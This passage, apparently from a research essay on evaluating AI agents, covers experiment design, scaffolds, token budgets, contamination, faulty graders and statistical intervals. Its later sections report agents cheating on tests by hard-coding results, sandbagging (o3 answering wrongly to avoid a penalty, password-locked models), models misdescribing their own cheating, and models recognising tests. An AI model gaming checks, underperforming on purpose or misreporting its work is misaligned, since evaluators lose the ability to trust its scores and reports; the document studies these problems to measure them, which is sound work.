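The experiments on data mixes varied a model's pretraining data, while most of the reinforcement learning experiments varied only the training that came afterwards. An experiment on the origins of agency has to vary both, because reinforcement learning may help only a model that has already learned what it needs from pretraining.

Researchers could pretrain base models on four mixes: ordinary text alone, text with code, text with mathematics, and text with both. Every base model gets the same cold start. One copy of each then gets no further training, another gets RLVR on mathematics, and a third gets agentic reinforcement learning. The researchers test the resulting 12 kinds of model in the same held-out environments.

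| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Text with code against text alone, after the cold start | Does reading code make a better agent? |
| Text with mathematics against text alone, after the cold start | Does reading mathematics make a better agent? |
| RLVR on mathematics against no further training, with the same pretraining | Does solving problems without tools carry over to acting? |
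| Agentic reinforcement learning against RLVR, with the same pretraining | Does practice at acting help more than practice at mathematics? |
| The gain from agentic reinforcement learning with code in pretraining against the gain without it | Does the benefit of practice depend on what the model read first? |

The comparison of gains is easy to misread because it depends on the scale. Suppose that agentic reinforcement learning raises the success rate from 5% to 15% for models that read only text, and from 12% to 40% for models that also read code. The gain is 10 percentage points without code and 28 with it, so on this scale code seems to nearly triple the benefit of reinforcement learning. The odds of success, however, rise by a factor of 3.4 without code and 4.9 with it, a much smaller difference. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

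The mixes with code need a second version that adds code without removing any text, as in the experiment by Petty and colleagues. Researchers also have to decide in advance whether pages that combine code with explanation count as code. They have to keep recorded agent runs out of every mix, because otherwise a model supposedly trained only on text may have been trained on thousands of tool calls.

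The cold start has to teach the models the format of a tool call but not how to do the task. A long cold start could hide the effects of pretraining, while a very short one could leave the text-only models unable to write a valid command. An agent task also takes far more computing per attempt than a mathematics problem, so the two kinds of reinforcement learning should get equal computing time instead of an equal number of attempts.

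Some of the held-out environments should involve no code or typed commands. One could be a booking desk where the agent fills in forms. If every test took place in a terminal, models trained on code would have an advantage simply from knowing the commands.

The later training starts from pretrained base models, so the 12 kinds of model require only four pretraining runs. But two models trained on the same mix can differ by chance, and three runs per mix would mean training 12 base models and 36 final ones. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days on 1,024 graphics processors, so 12 runs of that size would occupy the same cluster for about a year and a half. Smaller models train faster, but if they fail nearly every task, the experiment can't reveal any differences between them. It is probably best to use the smallest size at which even the text-only model sometimes succeeds.

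### Testing each ability alone

A battery of tests for an existing model can start with the six abilities that repairing the web shop required. Each test provides everything the model needs except the ability being tested.

| Ability | What the model gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | a state and an action | predict the result |
| Planning | the rules, the starting state and a goal that may be impossible | write a valid plan, or report that none exists |
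| Tool use | a correct plan and a set of tools, some of which fail | carry out the next step and read the result correctly |
| Tracking state | a record of actions that somebody else took | say what is true now |
| Repairing errors | a half-finished task with an error in it | find and correct the error |
| Keeping to the goal | clear instructions for a long task, with tempting side issues | finish the task without pursuing them |

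Tests of repair need care because a stronger model makes fewer errors, and those errors are harder to fix. Suppose model A fails only the ten hardest of 100 tasks and repairs three of them. Model B fails 50 tasks, including the same ten, and repairs 31, but only one of the hardest ten. B's repair rate is 62% and A's is 30%, although A is better at repairing hard failures. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) avoids this problem by having every model repair the same failed attempts. It also has each model repair its own failures, which is closer to what a user would see.

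The battery then needs tasks that combine the abilities, set in the same invented environments so that a difference between the separate and combined scores can't be due to a change of subject. The separate scores can be used to predict the combined one. If a model plans correctly on 90% of tasks and carries out a correct plan 80% of the time, it should complete about 72% of them. A score of 40% would suggest that it has trouble combining its abilities or doesn't make full use of them, as Everitt and colleagues found when models had to measure blocks and build with them. The 72% figure assumes that failures in planning and in carrying out plans are independent. If the same tasks are hard to plan and hard to carry out, the model should score somewhat higher than 72%.

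People should attempt the combined tasks with the same instructions and tools as the models, and evaluators should record the people's failures as well as their successes. This confirms that the tasks are possible and provides a baseline for the models' scores. For example, The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Such baselines are expensive for long tasks. At METR's rates, one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and METR's usual four attempts would cost $32,000.

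### Giving the model a fair chance

A low score may reflect the scaffold more than the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions. One scaffold was a simple loop, another made the model write a plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results contradicted this.

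The 28-point gap excludes attempts that a software fault interrupted. Counting those attempts as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap.

Scores also depend on how many tokens a model may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. On Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, scores kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks, so a small fixed budget can hide progress. The researchers recommend plotting a model's score against the number of tokens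 used.

In some runs, the model could submit up to 999 answers, and the software reported whether each was right. These runs show whether the model can reach the right answer at all, but most users can't give such feedback because they don't know the answer themselves. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also ran the same tasks without feedback.

The effect of a bigger token budget is easy to mistake for the effect of a better scaffold. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), agents did better on ARC-AGI-3 when the scaffold had them stop to report difficulties and then continue, but they also used more tokens in every comparison. The extra tokens may have caused the improvement, but the agents may also have used more tokens because they reached more levels and so had more to play. More reasoning doesn't always help. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues,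 2025), a higher reasoning setting brought no improvement in 21 of 36 comparisons.

METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks, fixes any problems there, and then tests the model on a separate set of tasks. This keeps evaluators from fitting the scaffold to the test tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the model's ability the scaffold fails to bring out.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues deliberately hid an ability in a model so they could measure how much of it different methods failed to bring out. They trained the model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password and compared the results with how well the model did with it.

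On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good examples and could only grade answers, reinforcement learning still often worked, as long as the model's initial answers were not too poor. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used.

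Evaluators could lock a copy of the model they want to test and try their own methods on it. Suppose the copy scores 60% with the password, 15% without it and 51% after elicitation. The share of the hidden ability that the method recovers is

(51 − 15) / (60 − 15) = 80%

The original experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, and an ability hidden by fine-tuning may be easier to bring out than one hidden by a poor scaffold. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) makes the check harder by adding a version of the locked model whose internal activity also changes when the password is missing.

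### Answers the model has already seen

A model may have seen the test tasks during training, or it may find the answers while taking the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent gets information it would not have in the realistic situation. Kapoor and colleagues found eight runs on AssistantBench, a test of web research, in which agents had located the benchmark's answers online. They also discarded all their results from one scaffold for τ-bench because its built-in examples included test questions. DebugML found widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark, using a tool that searches many transcripts together.

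The best protection is to write new tasks after the model's training ends and keep them private. Evaluators should also block or record internet access, and remove later versions of a program from any repository they give the agent. Private tasks can still leak to the company that runs the model. For open models, METR sends its private tasks only to hosting services that can process the data without keeping a record of it.

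A test that mixes old public tasks with new private ones can reveal contamination. If people find the two groups equally hard but a model does much better on the public tasks, some of those tasks were probably in its training data.

### Faulty tasks and graders

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found faulty tasks in seven and faulty grading in seven. In τ-bench, for example, 38% of the airline tasks are requests that the agent can't fulfil, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The agent passes these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

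KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 points because its checks varied the numbers in the input but not the shape or layout of the data. OSWorld understated performance because websites had changed since its release. These changes broke 13 of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser and lowered a leading open agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

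A single benchmark can overstate some agents' ability and understate others'. τ-bench rewards an agent that does nothing, but its airline tasks also contain mistakes and ambiguities that lower good agents' scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these faults understated leading agents' pass^5 (success in all five attempts) by nearly 50%.

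A language model that grades other models' work needs testing too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a judge that gave invented and correct records the same score, 0.987, because it checked only the form of the data and the agent's account of its work. It gave an empty data file with tidy documentation 0.648. On the same benchmark, a fixed program without a language model scored 96.8, while agents built on Kimi and Claude scored 97.5, because the scaffold handled most of the task.

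Evaluators can find many of these faults before they test any model. They can run an agent that does nothing, one that acts at random and a fixed script, which should all do badly. They should also run a program that carries out the known solution, which should pass every time. Zhu and colleagues turned such checks into a checklist, and applying it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, reduced overestimation by 33 points.

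### Shortcuts and cheating

Even a sound grader usually checks only the result, so evaluators also have to read the transcript to see how the agent reached it. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, used a language model to search transcripts from several of the benchmarks, and checked a sample of its findings by hand. Some agents had guessed an answer instead of searching for it, and others had written plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. The transcripts also showed that some scores were too low. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

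Such searches miss some cases. CAISI, NIST's centre for AI, built a similar tool for its old transcripts and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported, but it warns that it may have missed others. Evaluators can estimate how much a search misses by trying it on transcripts with known problems. METR (2025) has assembled a set that includes 103 unprompted attempts to get around a task's rules and 32 cases of models giving up with plenty of resources left. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead seeds its tasks with loopholes that a program can monitor, so evaluators can count cheating automatically.

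A test's result can depend heavily on how a few cheating runs are scored. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because little data remained for the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

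When a model cheats on some tasks, each way of scoring those runs assumes something about whether it could have done the tasks honestly. Suppose that a model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, which assumes that it could not have done any of the 20 tasks honestly. The score is 60% if cheating counts as success, which assumes that it could have done them all. It is 50% if evaluators leave those runs out, which assumes that the 20 tasks were no harder than the rest. That last assumption is unlikely to hold if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

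Evaluators should decide how to score cheating before they see any results, and report the rate of cheating next to the score. For a test of competence, the best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks.

Rates of cheating vary widely between models. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed GPT-6.2 Astra as cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Gray Swan averages results from 25 scenarios that it designed to measure cheating, so a model may cheat more or less often on an ordinary test.

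A model's surroundings also affect how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see teammates' work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Agents should therefore not have access to work from other test runs.

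Asking the model whether it cheated is not enough. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that in AISI's own cybersecurity tests, every model examined for cheating had attempted it at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so AISI also has people review transcripts before it publishes a result.

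### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects that it is being tested may try to infer what the evaluators want. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this in a test by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and that in about 70% of the samples it was completely wrong about what Apollo was measuring. A wrong guess can lead to a poor strategy and a low score. A model may also fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer incorrectly because good results in physics would bring a penalty.

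Developers now look for signs that a model is reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on such reasoning, which it terms "verbalized metagaming". But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Evaluators can estimate how much recognizing a test affects a model's results by preparing two versions of each task. One has obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names and an unusually tidy set of files, and the other resembles real work. If a model scores the same on both, recognition probably has little effect. Evaluators can also tell the model that it is taking a test and that they want its best work. This removes uncertainty about whether the task is a test, but the model may still have a reason to deliberately underperform.

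### When the test is too easy

A test stops measuring progress when the best models can do nearly all of it. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to 8 or 20 hours.

Mistakes in the questions can also limit scores. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older exam of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

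A test that is too hard is as uninformative as one that is too easy, since a score of zero doesn't distinguish a model that almost succeeds from one that makes no progress. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a score of zero rarely means complete inability and a score of 100% rarely means complete mastery. A test can avoid both problems by covering a wide range of difficulty, including tasks that some people can complete but no current model can. Evaluators should also keep a reserve of harder tasks, because they may not have time to write and check new ones before the next models arrive.

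### How many tasks are enough?

Running each task many times makes a score look precise, but it can't make up for having too few tasks. If a test has n tasks and evaluators run each one m times, the variance of the average score is

V = (B + W/m) / n

B is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √V. Running each task more times reduces only the part of V that comes from W.

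Suppose a model always solves 20 of 40 tasks and never solves the other 20. Then B is 0.25 and W is zero, so the interval around its 50% score is about plus or minus 15 points, no matter how many times the evaluators repeat the tasks. The table compares this case with two others. In the middle column, the model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves a third, and has an even chance on the rest, which is roughly how GPT-5 performed on METR's tasks near its time horizon.

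| Runs per task | Every task always or never solved | A third always, a third never, a third even | Every task an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±15 points | ±15 points | ±15 points |
| 6 | ±15 points | ±13 points | ±6 points |
| 100 | ±15 points | ±13 points | ±2 points |

Treating six runs of 40 tasks as 240 independent results would give an interval of 6 points in every case. Starace avoids this mistake with a clustered bootstrap, which draws questions at random from the test, with replacement, and keeps all attempts at a question together. It does this 5,000 times to measure how much the score varies. Narrowing the interval in the left column from 15 points to 5 would take about 384 tasks.

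A test needs fewer tasks to compare two models if both attempt the same ones. Suppose model A solves 24 of the 40 tasks and model B solves 17. The confidence intervals for their success rates overlap, but comparing their results task by task can still give evidence that A is better. If A solves eight tasks that B fails, and B solves only one that A fails, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time between equally good models.

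For a claim about general agency, the number of environments matters even more than the number of tasks. An agent that understands an environment will tend to succeed at many of its tasks, and one that misunderstands it will tend to fail at many. If each environment has k tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ

If a test has four environments of ten tasks each, and results within an environment have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times what it would be with 40 independent tasks, and the interval grows from 15 points to about 30. Evaluators should therefore prefer 40 environments with one task each. Even an agent that succeeded in all 40 might fail in up to 7% of similar environments.

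### What a failure can prove

If an agent completes a task honestly and the grader is sound, it has shown that it can do the task. A failure proves much less. When a model fails all k attempts at a task, the highest success rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If an agent fails every attempt at a task, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 39% after six attempts and 5% after 60. This bound applies only to the prompt, scaffold and budget that the evaluators used, and another set-up might raise the success rate.

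Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. In a test of translating French words, for example, the prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a dictionary. Under this definition it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every prompt.

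Evaluators can still build a strong case that a model lacks an ability. They should show that the model fails with several good scaffolds and that its score has stopped rising as the budget grows. The transcripts should show it making sensible attempts and getting the work wrong, rather than struggling with a broken tool. They should also show that their methods recover most of the ability in a locked model. If those methods recover only half of it, a low score is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

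The component tests can help narrow down why a model fails the combined tasks. If it passes all six component tests, it may need only better notes or a different scaffold. But a new scaffold is less likely to help if the model can't predict the effects of its own actions even when the evaluators have supplied everything else.
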